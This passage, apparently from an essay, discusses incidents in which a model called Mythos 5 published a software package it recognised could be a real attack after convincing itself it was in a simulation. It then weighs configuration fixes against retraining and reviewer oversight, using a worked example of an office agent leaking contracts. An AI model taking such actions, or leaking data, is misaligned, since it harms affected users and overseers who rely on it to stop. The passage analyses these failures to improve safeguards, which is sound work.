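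In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays objections from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic. Calvin pointed to a letter in which the company told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". By his account, Anthropic later walked the letter back. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, agreed that it could have handled the matter better.

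The letter was right that the incidents couldn't have happened without the connection, but access alone doesn't explain what the models did with it. Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. A model that stopped to ask at that point would have caused no harm despite the error. Both the access and the model's behaviour were necessary, so which one people call "the" cause mostly depends on which one they expect someone to fix.

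Correcting the configuration is the quickest fix and would have prevented all four incidents. Training a model to stop when it finds signs that a simulation may be real is slower and less certain, but it could also help with configuration errors that nobody has found yet. It makes sense for a developer to do both, but it then has to estimate how well they work together.

That estimate can be wrong even if each remedy works as intended. Suppose the office agent would otherwise leak 80 contracts a year. Retraining removes 80% of the leaks, and in a separate test, a human reviewer catches 90% of the original agent's leaks. If the two effects are independent, the firm should expect 80 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1.6 leaks a year. But retraining may have removed mainly the obvious leaks, which the reviewer would have caught anyway. If the reviewer catches only half of the 16 that remain, the firm should expect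 eight leaks a year. To find out, the firm has to test the reviewer on emails from the retrained agent.
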